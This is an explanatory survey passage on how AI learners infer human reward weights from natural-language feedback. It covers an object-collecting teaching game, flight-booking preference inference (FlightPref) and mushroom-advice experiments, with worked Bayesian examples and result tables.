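The messages come from a two-player online game. The learner steers a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner, and has eight seconds to collect some of them. Each object is worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher sees the values as well as the colours and shapes. She watches the learner play, then sends as many chat messages as she likes. The pair plays ten rounds, each with a new layout, for a bonus that depends on the learner's score.

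The values follow a hidden rule in which colour sets the sign and shape sets the magnitude. In one version, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Sumers and colleagues made 36 versions by shuffling three colours and three shapes, and gave each teacher one of them as her preferences. The learner therefore has to infer nine weights w, one for each combination of colour and shape. Assigned preferences are artificial, but they let the researchers check the learner's inferences against the true weights, which would be unknown if the teachers used their real tastes.

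Eight seconds is only long enough to reach one corner. There are four corners and 31 ways to take at least one of the five objects in each, so a round is a choice among 124 sets of objects.

Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs, who played 1,040 rounds in all. Some learners ignored their teachers, who became frustrated. Some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages.

### Praise, description and instruction

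Sumers and colleagues divided the messages into three forms, drawing on research into human teaching. In evaluative feedback, the teacher judges what the learner just did. In imperative feedback, the teacher says what the learner should or should not have done. In descriptive feedback, the teacher says which features are good or bad.

| Form | Example | What the judgement is about | Share of rounds |
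|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | The objects the learner just collected | 63% |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | The features the message names | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in the place the message points to | 6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. They are also estimates, because they come from a classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled messages from pilot experiments.

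Imperatives, the form closest to the commands in the video game and the simulated houses, are therefore the rarest kind of feedback. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the task, because it is easier to say that pink squares are good than to describe the best route through a corner. Imperatives would probably be more common in a house, where "go to the kitchen" is a complete instruction.

Praise, by contrast, is common. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used a nearly identical earlier game and found that "good job" was the most frequent two-word phrase among teachers who could see the colours and shapes, ahead of "yellow circle".

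Teachers also began mostly with description and moved to evaluation as their learners improved, a pattern that education researchers call scaffolding. Beginners need description because hearing "not a good move" doesn't tell them what to collect instead. Once they know the rule, "good job" is enough to confirm it. In the sixth round, learners happened to score badly on the layout and teachers went back to describing, which supports this explanation over fatigue.

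*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) categorises feedback differently. It calls descriptive feedback "a weakly defined term in the literature" and uses the term for feedback about features rather than particular instances of behaviour. The distinction matters for the mathematics below because a remark about one feature is much easier to learn from than a remark about a whole collection of objects.

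### From a message to a set of weights

The method does not model which words a teacher would choose. It reduces each utterance to a sentiment score, ζ, and a list f of the features the sentiment concerns. The simplest of the three learners, which Sumers and colleagues call "literal", works as follows:

1. Split the messages at punctuation marks and treat each piece as a separate utterance.
2. Score the sentiment with VADER, a word-list tool for social media posts. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and the learner multiplies them by 30.
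3. Use the classifier to decide which form of feedback the utterance is.
4. Find the features. For praise or criticism, count the objects the learner just collected. For an instruction, count the objects in the corner it mentions. For a description, search for words such as "pink", "magenta" or "violet". Then scale f so that its entries add up to 1.
5. Update the weights.

VADER measures sentiment crudely. In its list of intensifiers in NLTK, a language-processing library, "quite" strengthens a word exactly as much as "very" does, although British and American listeners may not hear the two as equally strong.

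The last step uses Bayesian linear regression, which assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise

The product f · w is the average weight of the objects under discussion, which represents their average value to the teacher. The speaker model treats the warmth of her feedback as this average plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5), so the learner begins about 95% sure that the weight lies between −10 and 10.

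Take "The light-blue squares are high valued", which scores +13. It concerns a single feature, so f has a 1 for blue squares and 0 everywhere else. In Bayesian regression, precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, and the new mean is an average of the old mean and the new observation, each weighted by its precision:

new variance = 1 / (1/25 + 1/0.5) ≈ 0.49

new mean = 0.49 × (0/25 + 13/0.5) ≈ 12.7

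One sentence has moved the weight almost all the way to the score and cut its variance from 25 to about 0.5. The new weight is above the true maximum of 10, but this does no harm if all the weights are inflated alike.

Now suppose that the learner collects one pink square and one pink circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. Each feature gets an entry of 0.5 in f, so the praise is evidence about the average of the two weights. That average starts with a variance of 12.5, and the same formula gives

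new variance of the average = 1 / (1/12.5 + 1/0.5) ≈ 0.48

new mean of the average = 0.48 × 17/0.5 ≈ 16.3

Both weights move to about 16.3. But the praise provides no evidence about the difference between them, which keeps its original variance of 50. Each weight equals the average plus or minus half the difference, so its variance is

0.48 + 50/4 ≈ 13

The learner is now nearly certain that the two weights average about 16 but has little idea what each one is. Both could be 16, or the square could be worth 25 and the circle 7. This is a credit-assignment problem because the learner can't tell which feature earned the praise. Hearing "good job" again after the same haul would not help it separate the two weights.

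A description can resolve this ambiguity. If the teacher then describes pink squares alone, in a comment that scores +13, their weight falls to 13.1. The weight for pink circles rises to 19.3, because the circles now account for more of the earlier praise, and the variance of that weight drops from 13 to 2.3. Treating all forms of feedback as evidence about the same w is attractive mainly because it lets them be combined in this way.

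Trying another haul can also help. At the start of each round, the learner draws a set of weights at random from its current beliefs and picks the best haul for those weights. With a variance of 13 in those beliefs, the learner will sometimes favour squares and sometimes circles, and the teacher's reactions can then help it tell the two shapes' weights apart.

Demonstrations have much the same weakness as praise. Sumers and colleagues point out in the earlier study that a learner who watches a teacher collect a pink circle can't tell whether the colour, the shape or both mattered.

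### Bare mentions and silence

Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" or "top left" to mean that these were good. VADER finds no sentiment in such a message and scores it 0, which the literal learner treats as evidence that the object is worth nothing. After the praise in the example above, a bare "pink squares" would lower the weight for pink squares from 16.3 to 0.6 and raise the weight for pink circles to 30.9, so the learner would pursue pink circles instead of the squares the teacher meant to recommend.

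When an utterance mentions a feature or a place but has a neutral score, the pragmatic learner assumes a score of +15. The same "pink squares" then gives the two weights values of 15.0 and 17.5. Sumers and colleagues justify the rule with Grice's principle that speakers say no more than they need to, so a teacher who expects "pink squares" to be understood has no reason to add "are good".

Speakers try to be relevant, so the pragmatic learner also assumes that any feature the teacher doesn't mention is useless for the decision. After each update, it makes a second update with a score of −30 for all the features the first did not concern. Their weights therefore fall gradually unless the teacher brings them up.

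The second rule has a stronger effect than the name of its principle, relevance, suggests. An irrelevant feature should have a weight of 0, but the weights start at 0, so a score of −30 makes them negative, and the learner begins to avoid objects merely because nobody has mentioned them. This is often reasonable in this game, because collecting a few good objects is better than collecting more objects with bad ones among them.

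Both rules are shortcuts that Sumers and colleagues chose over the recursive reasoning in the cookie example. They tuned the −30 by trying different values.

### Learning the mapping from data

The literal and pragmatic learners depend on hand-made word lists for colours, shapes and corners, which somebody would have to rewrite for every new task. As an alternative, Sumers and colleagues trained a small neural network end to end. It learns to infer the nine weights directly from the message and the objects the learner collected, without a built-in definition of praise or list of colour words. They compare this to training a cleaning robot at the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner's preferences.

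The researchers had little data for training the network. Most rounds in the human game ended with a positive score, and a network trained on all of them might learn to predict positive scores whatever the message said. They therefore discarded positive rounds until these made up half the data, which left 388 rounds from 98 teachers. They then replayed each round under all 36 versions of the hidden rule, swapping the colours and shapes in both the collected objects and the message. This produced nearly 14,000 examples. They always tested the network on teachers and versions it had not seen in training.

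The network learned to treat the forms of feedback differently. It mapped typical descriptions to the features they named, regardless of what the learner had just collected, and applied praise and criticism to the collected objects.

### Scores with live teachers

Sumers and colleagues then recruited 148 more people and paired each with one of the three artificial learners. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score. The first two columns average over ten rounds, including the early ones in which the learner knows almost nothing. In the replays, the learners received the messages that teachers had sent to human players. The last column comes from a separate test in which each learner received descriptions from many teachers and played 100 other layouts.

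| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers | Descriptions from many teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | – |

The two pragmatic rules added 8.1 points with live teachers, and an estimated 7.8 points over live and replayed rounds together (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The rules almost certainly help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. They made the largest difference with descriptions, where one would expect to find most bare mentions and most meaningful silences.

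The pragmatic learner scored higher with descriptions alone (58.2) than with evaluations alone (50.4), which is consistent with the difficulty of assigning credit from evaluations. It scored much lower with imperatives alone (31.7), since a learner told to go to the top left corner learns little about which of the five objects there are good.

Live teaching had an advantage over replayed messages, and this advantage grew from round to round. A live teacher can see what the learner has misunderstood and respond to it, but a replayed message may correct a mistake that this learner never made.

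The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human learners, but the human learners also saw their score after every round. Sumers and colleagues showed the score to keep players engaged, and acknowledge that it gave them information about the rewards that the artificial learners lacked. People who had to rely on the messages alone would probably have scored lower.

Human learners were also at a disadvantage because they had to steer the robot against the clock, while the programs just picked one of the 124 hauls. In the earlier game, Sumers and colleagues showed some players the values directly, and these players still averaged 168 of a possible 186 points. They lost about 10% to haste and clumsiness even though they had nothing to infer. The teachers also came from different recruitment sites, Amazon Mechanical Turk for the human pairs and Prolific for the artificial learners. The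 figure of 44.3 is a useful reference point, but it doesn't establish that the pragmatic learner understands feedback nearly as well as a person does.

### Where the learners go wrong

The network failed on descriptions with negative sentiment, such as a warning that some colour is bad. Teachers seldom phrased things this way, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that more data would help. But the network's design adds to the problem because it represents a message as the average of its words, so "pink is good, yellow is bad" and "yellow is good, pink is bad" have the same representation. The literal learner distinguishes them by splitting each message at the comma.

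The network did better than the literal learner when it learned from the whole group's messages, but only matched it when it learned from one live teacher at a time. Sumers and colleagues suspect that the network is vulnerable to personal styles of communication. Messages from many people dilute any one teacher's odd habits, but a household robot would hear the same owner, or the same few, every day.

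All three learners also need a list of features that matches what the speaker has in mind. In the earlier game, some teachers saw only the objects' values, not the colours and shapes that their learners saw, so they had to send messages such as "first one was -7". Their learners averaged 59 points, the same as players with no teacher, compared with 100 when the teachers could also see colours and shapes. Teachers who demonstrated instead of chatting did about equally well whether or not they could see these features. A robot whose owner calls a kitchen "unwelcoming" is in a similar position to the chat learners if none of its features corresponds to that word.

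Even with shared features, a teacher may deliberately simplify what she teaches. In *Show or tell?*, a follow-up with a similar game, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) suggest that some teachers did this, choosing rules that were good enough to raise the score. If a teacher says "pink is good" because most pink objects are, a learner that treats her words as a report of her preferences will get the exceptions wrong.

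Praise is also less straightforward than the regression assumes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. They told each trainer that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Trainers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, they rated the first step of that route +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

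The regression would infer weights with opposite signs from these reactions, although the trainers had the same goal and were watching the same step. They were rating the dog against its past performance. Their feedback was numeric, but "good job" may well work the same way, particularly when a teacher is encouraging a beginner. Sumers and colleagues mention an alternative theory in which the teacher responds to what the learner seems to want rather than to what it did, but they did not implement it.

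The rule about unmentioned features carries a more serious risk. It suits this game because the teachers earned money by naming what mattered, and no feature was embarrassing to mention. Even so, Sumers and colleagues observed in the earlier game that many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects but were slow to mention other useful facts, such as that triangles were worthless, or never mentioned them.

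An owner might want a quiet kitchen robot but think it rude to complain about noise. Each time she says "that was quick", the rule lowers the weight for quiet. Sumers and colleagues did not test such a speaker, so this failure is an inference from the model, but it follows directly from the second update. More feedback would make the error worse, since every polite remark that leaves out noise counts as evidence that she doesn't mind it. Where most people share her manners, the robot would make the same mistake with most owners.

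When people are asked which features matter, the ones they leave out become more informative. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two options and then describe which features were important to the choice. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method assumes that she would still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights, and adds the swapped pair to the training data. This treats weight as irrelevant rather than bad, and only for the values in that comparison. Peng and colleagues considered assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters, but chose this more cautious assumption.

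In a test with 36 people, reward models trained on these richer answers were more accurate than models trained on comparisons alone, especially when only a few features mattered. The people who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer, but with 12 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. A reticent owner might still not mention noise, but she would have to omit it while answering a direct question.

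Large language models have since made the hand-made word lists unnecessary. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate which features a remark concerns and how far to shift their weights. Its update keeps the weights of unmentioned features close to their current values instead of lowering them.

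## Flight booking and what a choice of words reveals

None of the learners in the object-collecting game modeled how a person's preferences affect her choice of words. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built such a model for an assistant that books flights. A customer who says "the JetBlue flight" identifies one of the flights on the screen. By naming the airline and not the price, she also hints at why she wants it. The assistant can use that hint on her next trip, when the flights are different.

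### A speaker with two aims

Their speaker model is a mixture of two terms:

P(u | w, c) = α × P_action(u | w, c) + (1 − α) × P_describe(u | w)

The action term covers words chosen to get the right flight booked now. The customer settles on a flight a that suits her weights w, then picks words that would lead a listener to that flight. Adding up over the flights on offer gives

P_action(u | w, c) = Σ P(u | a, c) × P(a | w, c)

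The first factor comes from a network trained to identify which flight an utterance refers to. For the second, Lin and colleagues assume she always refers to the best flight on the list, which is the noisy-choice formula with β at infinity.

The description term covers words a customer chooses to tell the assistant what she likes in general. It leaves out the context c because a customer with this aim would write "anything but american" no matter which flights she saw. A second network learns from data how well an utterance fits a set of reward weights.

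The number α measures how nearsighted the speaker is. When α is 1, she cares only about today's booking, so the assistant learns about her preferences only through the flight she picked. Command-based methods such as Fu and colleagues' make this assumption. When α is 0, she describes her preferences regardless of which flights are available. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for every customer and every remark.

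Both terms depend on what else she could have said. Lin and colleagues use a fixed list of short utterances from their training data as the alternatives.

After each round, the assistant multiplies its current beliefs by the new evidence:

P(w | u₁, …, u_i) ∝ P(u_i | w, c_i) × P(w | u₁, …, u_{i−1})

### One expensive JetBlue flight

Suppose three flights are on offer, and the only JetBlue flight is also the only expensive one. The customer either likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, and the assistant initially considers these equally likely. She says "the JetBlue flight".

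Either kind of customer would pick this flight, and either could point to it equally well with "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". The action term is therefore 0.5 for both, and her choice alone leaves the odds even. The description term separates them. Say that a customer describing her tastes would use these words with probability 0.5 if she liked JetBlue and 0.05 if she liked expensive flights. With α at 0.5,

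likes JetBlue: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

likes expensive flights: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

P(likes JetBlue | "the JetBlue flight") = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.275) ≈ 0.65

On her next trip, she can choose a cheap JetBlue flight, an expensive Delta flight or a cheap Southwest flight. She asks for "the 9 a.m. flight", which is the JetBlue one. A customer who likes JetBlue and one who likes expensive flights are equally unlikely to say this to describe their tastes (0.02, say). But the one who likes expensive flights would have chosen Delta, so the action term is 0 for her and perhaps 0.2 for the one who likes JetBlue. The mixture is therefore 0.11 if she likes JetBlue and 0.01 if she likes expensive flights, which raises the probability that she likes JetBlue to 0.95.

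| Probability that she likes JetBlue | Action only (α = 1) | Mixture (α = 0.5) | Description only (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After "the JetBlue flight" | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| After "the 9 a.m. flight" as well | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The mixture learns something from both remarks, while each of the simpler models learns nothing from one of them. Its inferences are also less confident and never certain, because it always assigns some probability to the possibility that she was describing her tastes and not choosing from the list, even when she says something as specific as "the 9 a.m. flight".

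A real assistant has to consider far more than two candidate preferences. The customer might like JetBlue a lot and cheap flights a little, and so take the expensive JetBlue flight. An assistant that looked only at the flight could conclude that she enjoys paying more. Her words make JetBlue the more likely reason, but they don't show how she feels about price.

### The booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected a dataset called FlightPref. They paired workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk as customer and assistant. The customer saw a list of weights, hidden from the assistant, for eight features: four airlines, price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, and how long before a meeting the flight arrived. Each weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there were 390,625 possible sets of weights.

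In the first round, the customer described the flight she wanted from a set of three. In each of up to five further rounds, the pair saw three new flights, and the assistant could guess which one she wanted or ask her for another description. They gained 25 points for a correct guess, lost 100 for a wrong one, and lost 20 for asking. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. The instructions also encouraged this by having them imagine an assistant who knows that "Bob hates redeyes" and books accordingly.

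The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games, or about three per game. Some only identified a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others were attempts to state all of a customer's preferences at once. Many did some of both, such as "one stop that is short," which picks out a flight and also suggests a general dislike of long stops. Even the most thorough customers rarely made clear how they would trade one feature against another.

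Lin and colleagues then had their model read the customers' messages in the assistant's place. After each message, they tested the model's average estimate of the weights on 1,000 random sets of three flights. They scored it by how often the same flight was best under both the estimated and the true weights. This is a stricter test than booking the flight a customer has just described, because the assistant has to choose without further instructions.

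| Method | Accuracy on new sets of flights (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 |
| Action only | 52.8 |
| Description only | 57.8 |
| Action and description | 59.1 |
| Oracle that knows three of the eight weights | 60.2 |
| Oracle that picks the better single model each round | 62.9 |
| Oracle that knows four of the eight weights | 64.7 |

The mixture beats the action-only model by 6.3 points and the description-only model by 1.3, and both differences are statistically significant. Most of the benefit over older methods therefore comes from treating words as descriptions of preferences, and combining the two sources adds a little more.

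The oracles, which are programs given information that no real assistant would have, help to show how good 59.1% is. One is given the exact values of three randomly chosen weights and nothing about the other five, and it does only slightly better than the mixture. The assistant therefore learned about as much from a few casual remarks as it would have from three exact weights.

Modelling how speakers choose their words also improved accuracy. Lin and colleagues tried two versions that inferred probable weights directly from an utterance, without estimating how likely a customer with those weights was to say it. Accuracy fell to 53.6% and 52.7%.

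### Words first, then choices

The mixture generally outperformed the action-only model by the widest margin when the assistant had heard few utterances. Lin and colleagues observe that customers tend to mention their most extreme preferences, which determine many of their future choices. A single booking is much less informative because many sets of weights would lead to the same flight.

After several rounds, the words become repetitive. A customer who cares most about JetBlue, for example, keeps mentioning it. But her choices keep adding information, because each one implies that she prefers her flight to two new alternatives, taking all eight features together. In one real example, the customer mentioned price and stops, but the flight she wanted also suggested that she liked to arrive well before her meeting. Choices could also reveal what the owner who never complains about noise leaves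 unsaid.

The multiplication in the update does not account for this repetition. If the customer faced the first set of flights three times and said "the JetBlue flight" each time, the probability that she likes JetBlue would be 0.65 after the first time, 0.77 after the second and 0.86 after the third. These figures are correct if she chooses her words afresh each time, but too high if she is repeating a phrase that worked.

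The evidence about later rounds is also thin. The mixture significantly outperformed the description-only model only after five or more utterances, and Lin and colleagues had fewer than 50 such cases. These cases came from games in which the human assistant still needed help after several rounds, so the customers' words may have been unusually hard to learn from. That would make their choices look more valuable than they usually are.

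The assistant also has to work out from the words which flight the customer chose. The network that does this picked the right flight 74% of the time, so in about a quarter of rounds the action term was based on the wrong flight. When Lin and colleagues skipped those rounds, the mixture's lead over the description-only model after six utterances grew by about four points, to six. They suggest that a booking site could let customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

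Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show how much an assistant can learn from clearly observed choices. They removed the descriptions from the task, reduced the features to four, and told the assistant which flight the simulated customer had chosen. An ideal Bayesian program scored 58% on new flights after one round and 81% after five. The best of eight language models without special training, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%, and several others hardly improved. Three smaller models, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses, reached 68% to 76%. These guesses were often wrong in early rounds, but the models learned more from them than from the correct answers.

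In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of one of these models to find out why. The model trained on the guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. The researchers could also decode beliefs about the customer's preferences from the first model's internal activity, and these beliefs were closer to the Bayesian program's.

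### "The cheap jetblue flight"

The second oracle in the table chooses whichever of the two simpler models does better in each round. It beats the mixture by 3.8 points, so fixing α at 0.5 loses some performance. Description-only did much better on remarks like "i would never fly with delta and american". Action-only did best, by 37 points, on "the cheaper the better". That remark covers only one of the eight features, though it sounds like a general preference, and the chosen flight provides evidence about the others.

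An assistant without the oracle's knowledge has to guess which kind of remark the customer is making. Lin and colleagues give the example "i like the cheap jetblue flight", and leave open whether the customer likes JetBlue in general or wants that flight for some other reason and is using the airline's name to identify it. In the worked example, the probability that the customer likes JetBlue would be 0.52 with α at 0.9 and 0.84 with α at 0.1, so the answer depends heavily on a number that the assistant cannot observe directly.

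People often add words they don't need, so a redundant word doesn't settle what a customer values. If there is only one JetBlue flight, "jetblue" identifies it and "cheap" is redundant. The customer may have added "cheap" because price matters to her, or just because the low fare stands out. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) reviews evidence that speakers routinely mention an object's colour when its size would be enough to identify it, and that they do so more when the colour is unusual.

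Peng and colleagues reused some of the FlightPref messages and assumed that every feature a customer named was important to her, though she may have named it only to identify a flight. They had GPT-4 mark the features each message treated as important, and learned the direction of each preference from comparisons. With these marks, their reward model needed fewer examples than one trained on comparisons of flights alone. The assumption was safer in their mushroom study, which asked people directly which features mattered.

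Sumers and colleagues address a related ambiguity by inferring how far ahead the speaker is thinking. Assistants that remember their users often face the same ambiguity. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a coding assistant that turns users' corrections into lasting rules. It treats "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as a temporary constraint and stores no rule when it can't tell how widely a correction applies. Lin and colleagues' assistant would instead adjust its beliefs slightly after every ambiguous remark. It could then learn from customers who only hint at their preferences, but it could also mistake a series of one-off requests for a lasting preference.

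Even a correctly understood choice can mislead. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. A real preference also may not apply in every situation. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models in situations that called for setting aside a still-valid preference, and found that the models tended to apply it anyway.

### Borrowed preferences and the best games

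Lin and colleagues assigned the customers their preferences, as Sumers and colleagues did with the teachers in the object-collecting game. The customers were therefore translating a list of numbers into English. They had nothing to be embarrassed about, and they knew exactly how much they cared about each feature.

The same weights produced the simulated customers' words and choices, as the speaker model assumes. But when Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their own flight preferences and then choose from five sets of three flights, the choices did not always match the stated preferences. Every system, including the ideal Bayesian program, predicted these choices less accurately than those of the simulated customers. If a customer says that price matters most and then pays extra to leave later, a model with one set of weights has to treat one of these signals as noise.

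Random weights also made unusual tastes as common as ordinary ones, so half of the customers with a view on price preferred to pay more. Starting with all preferences equally likely was correct in this game, but it would ignore common knowledge about real travellers. If nine in ten people who pick the expensive JetBlue flight do so for the airline, the assistant should start with a 0.9 probability that the airline is the reason, and hearing "the JetBlue flight" only raises this to 0.94. Lin and colleagues suggest learning a more natural prior from people's real preferences.

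The test set also inflates the results, because Lin and colleagues reserved the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation. The figures in the table therefore describe pairs who communicated unusually well, and vague or careless customers ended up mostly in the training data. The bias may be smaller than it looks, because pairs scored highly partly by needing few messages, which gave the model less to learn from in each game. Still, an assistant for the general public would probably do worse than 59.1%. All the workers were in the United States, so the results also don't show whether a speaker model learned from these workers would suit customers who state their wishes less directly.

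## Mushroom advice and the cost of misjudging the speaker

Lin and colleagues assumed that every customer split her attention evenly between booking today's flight and describing her lasting tastes. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues let the listener infer the split from what the speaker says. The speakers are guides who advise tourists on which mushrooms to pick, and good advice depends on how many mushrooms the tourist will later pick without the guide.

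### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

Every mushroom in the game has one of three colours and one of three textures. Green adds 2 points, red adds nothing and blue takes 2 away. Spots add 1, a solid texture adds nothing and stripes take 1 away. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. Each patch holds three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. The guide can see the first patch and knows these point values, called the weights w, but the tourist doesn't know them.

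The guide can make one statement, either an instruction or a description. An instruction names a mushroom to take, as in "take the spotted red one". A description gives the value of one feature, as in "blue is −2". A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. After a description, he rules out every set of feature values that conflicts with it, averages over the rest, and favours the mushrooms that score best on that average.

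The horizon, H, is the number of picks the tourist will make on the strength of the advice. The first is in the patch the guide can see, and he makes the others alone in patches she can't see. She values an utterance u at

U(u) = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

The present reward is what the tourist can expect from the visible patch, and the future reward is his average reward over all 84 possible patches. The guide then chooses each utterance with probability proportional to exp(β × U), which is the same noisy-choice formula as before.

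Suppose an instruction is worth 2.0 now and 0.3 later, while a description is worth 1.5 now and 0.9 later.

| Horizon H | Value of the instruction | Value of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

An instruction generalises badly because only a third of patches contain the mushroom it names. A literal listener told "Take the spotted green one", which is the best mushroom in the game, averages 0.75 points per patch. If he is told "green is +2" instead, he averages about 1.28. Someone who knew all the weights would average 1.75.

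In patches this small, a description can often single out the best mushroom, so descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even when H is 1. Sumers and colleagues also simulated larger patches, where instructions had a clearer advantage at short horizons.

### Inferring the horizon

A pragmatic listener reasons backwards through this speaker model to the weights, and for that he needs a value for H. If he assumes that H is 1, he treats the advice as a remark about one patch and generalises cautiously. If he assumes that H is 4, he treats it as a general lesson and may read too much into it. Sumers and colleagues' third option is to infer the horizon and the weights together:

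P(w | u, c) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, c, H) P(H) P(w)

Here c is the visible patch, and the sum runs over the horizons the guide might have in mind.

Whether a guide gives an instruction or a description is evidence about the guide's horizon. When β is 3 and the two utterances in the table are the only options, a guide with a horizon of 1 gives the instruction with probability 0.82, and a guide with a horizon of 4 gives it with probability 0.27. If the two horizons are initially equally likely, hearing the instruction raises the probability of a horizon of 1 to 0.75, and hearing the description lowers it to 0.20.

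The listener can then decide how far to generalise. Suppose a guide says "take the spotted red one" when the other two mushrooms are blue. She is probably thinking only of this patch, so the listener learns that this mushroom is better than the blue ones, but not whether the reason is the spots, the red or the lack of blue. "Spots are +1" would also lead him to pick the spotted red mushroom, but it gives the reason and suggests that she expects him to use it again.

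### Advice from 99 guides

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online, taught them the weights and dropped 20 who failed comprehension or attention checks. The other 99 each advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances. Each tourist's itinerary showed the visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones. The guides chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They never learned what the tourists did with the advice, so they had to judge for themselves what would help.

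As the theory predicts, they favoured instructions for tourists with a single patch to visit and descriptions for the rest. Sumers and colleagues then gave the utterances to several artificial listeners. The last column below shows the listeners' regret in a second test, in which they also learned from the mushrooms they picked. Regret is the number of points they lost over 25 picks compared with always picking the best mushroom.

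| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the speaker model perfectly, even in an experiment that controlled the horizon. If a guide gives a tourist with four patches advice suited to one patch, knowing the true horizon leads the listener to misread what she meant. But the difference is only 0.01, and the listener that knew the horizon did better on regret. Assuming the wrong horizon made a clearer difference, at least for the listener that always assumed 1, which earned 0.11 less than the one that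 inferred it.

Sumers and colleagues set β to 3 because this worked best on the same utterances, which slightly inflates the pragmatic listeners' results. But the inferring listener scored between 0.91 and 0.94 with any whole number from 2 to 10, so the choice matters little.

### True statements and useful exaggerations

Compared with a literal reading, inferring the horizon gained 0.42 points on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions, a difference the average does not show.

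The loss comes from an assumption about honesty. A guide who cares only about the tourist's score has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a patch has one spotted mushroom, and spots really are worth 1. The literal listener chooses noisily, so he picks that mushroom 91% of the time if he hears "spots are +1" and 99.5% of the time if he hears "spots are +2". *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, simulated speakers with this motive. They told the truth only 33% of the time, but their listeners chose the best option 77% of the time, compared with 50% when speakers picked true statements at random.

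Real guides almost always told the truth, even when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. The pragmatic listener's model of the speaker included no preference for truth, so after hearing "spots are +1" it still treated +2 as quite likely. A listener that reasoned pragmatically about instructions but interpreted descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98 on these utterances, better than any listener in the table.

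Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, later modeled a speaker who wants the listener both to believe true things and to act well. These aims can conflict, because a statement can be true but unhelpful, like "red is 0", or false but helpful. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) puts language models in the guide's role to test which aim better explains their choices.

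### Is it safer to assume that nobody is teaching?

The pragmatic listener also assumes that the speaker is trying to help him learn. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* what happens if she isn't. They studied demonstrations, but the argument applies to any signal. A literal person does what she wants done, while a pedagogic person chooses whatever will best teach the robot. A robot is likewise literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

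In their example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to infer whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. A literal person who may use the grass takes the grass or the pavement equally often. A pedagogic person who may use it always does, to make the point. Now the robot, starting from even odds, sees someone on the pavement. The literal robot computes

P(grass allowed | pavement) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 1/3

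The pedagogic robot puts the probability at 0, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have walked on it.

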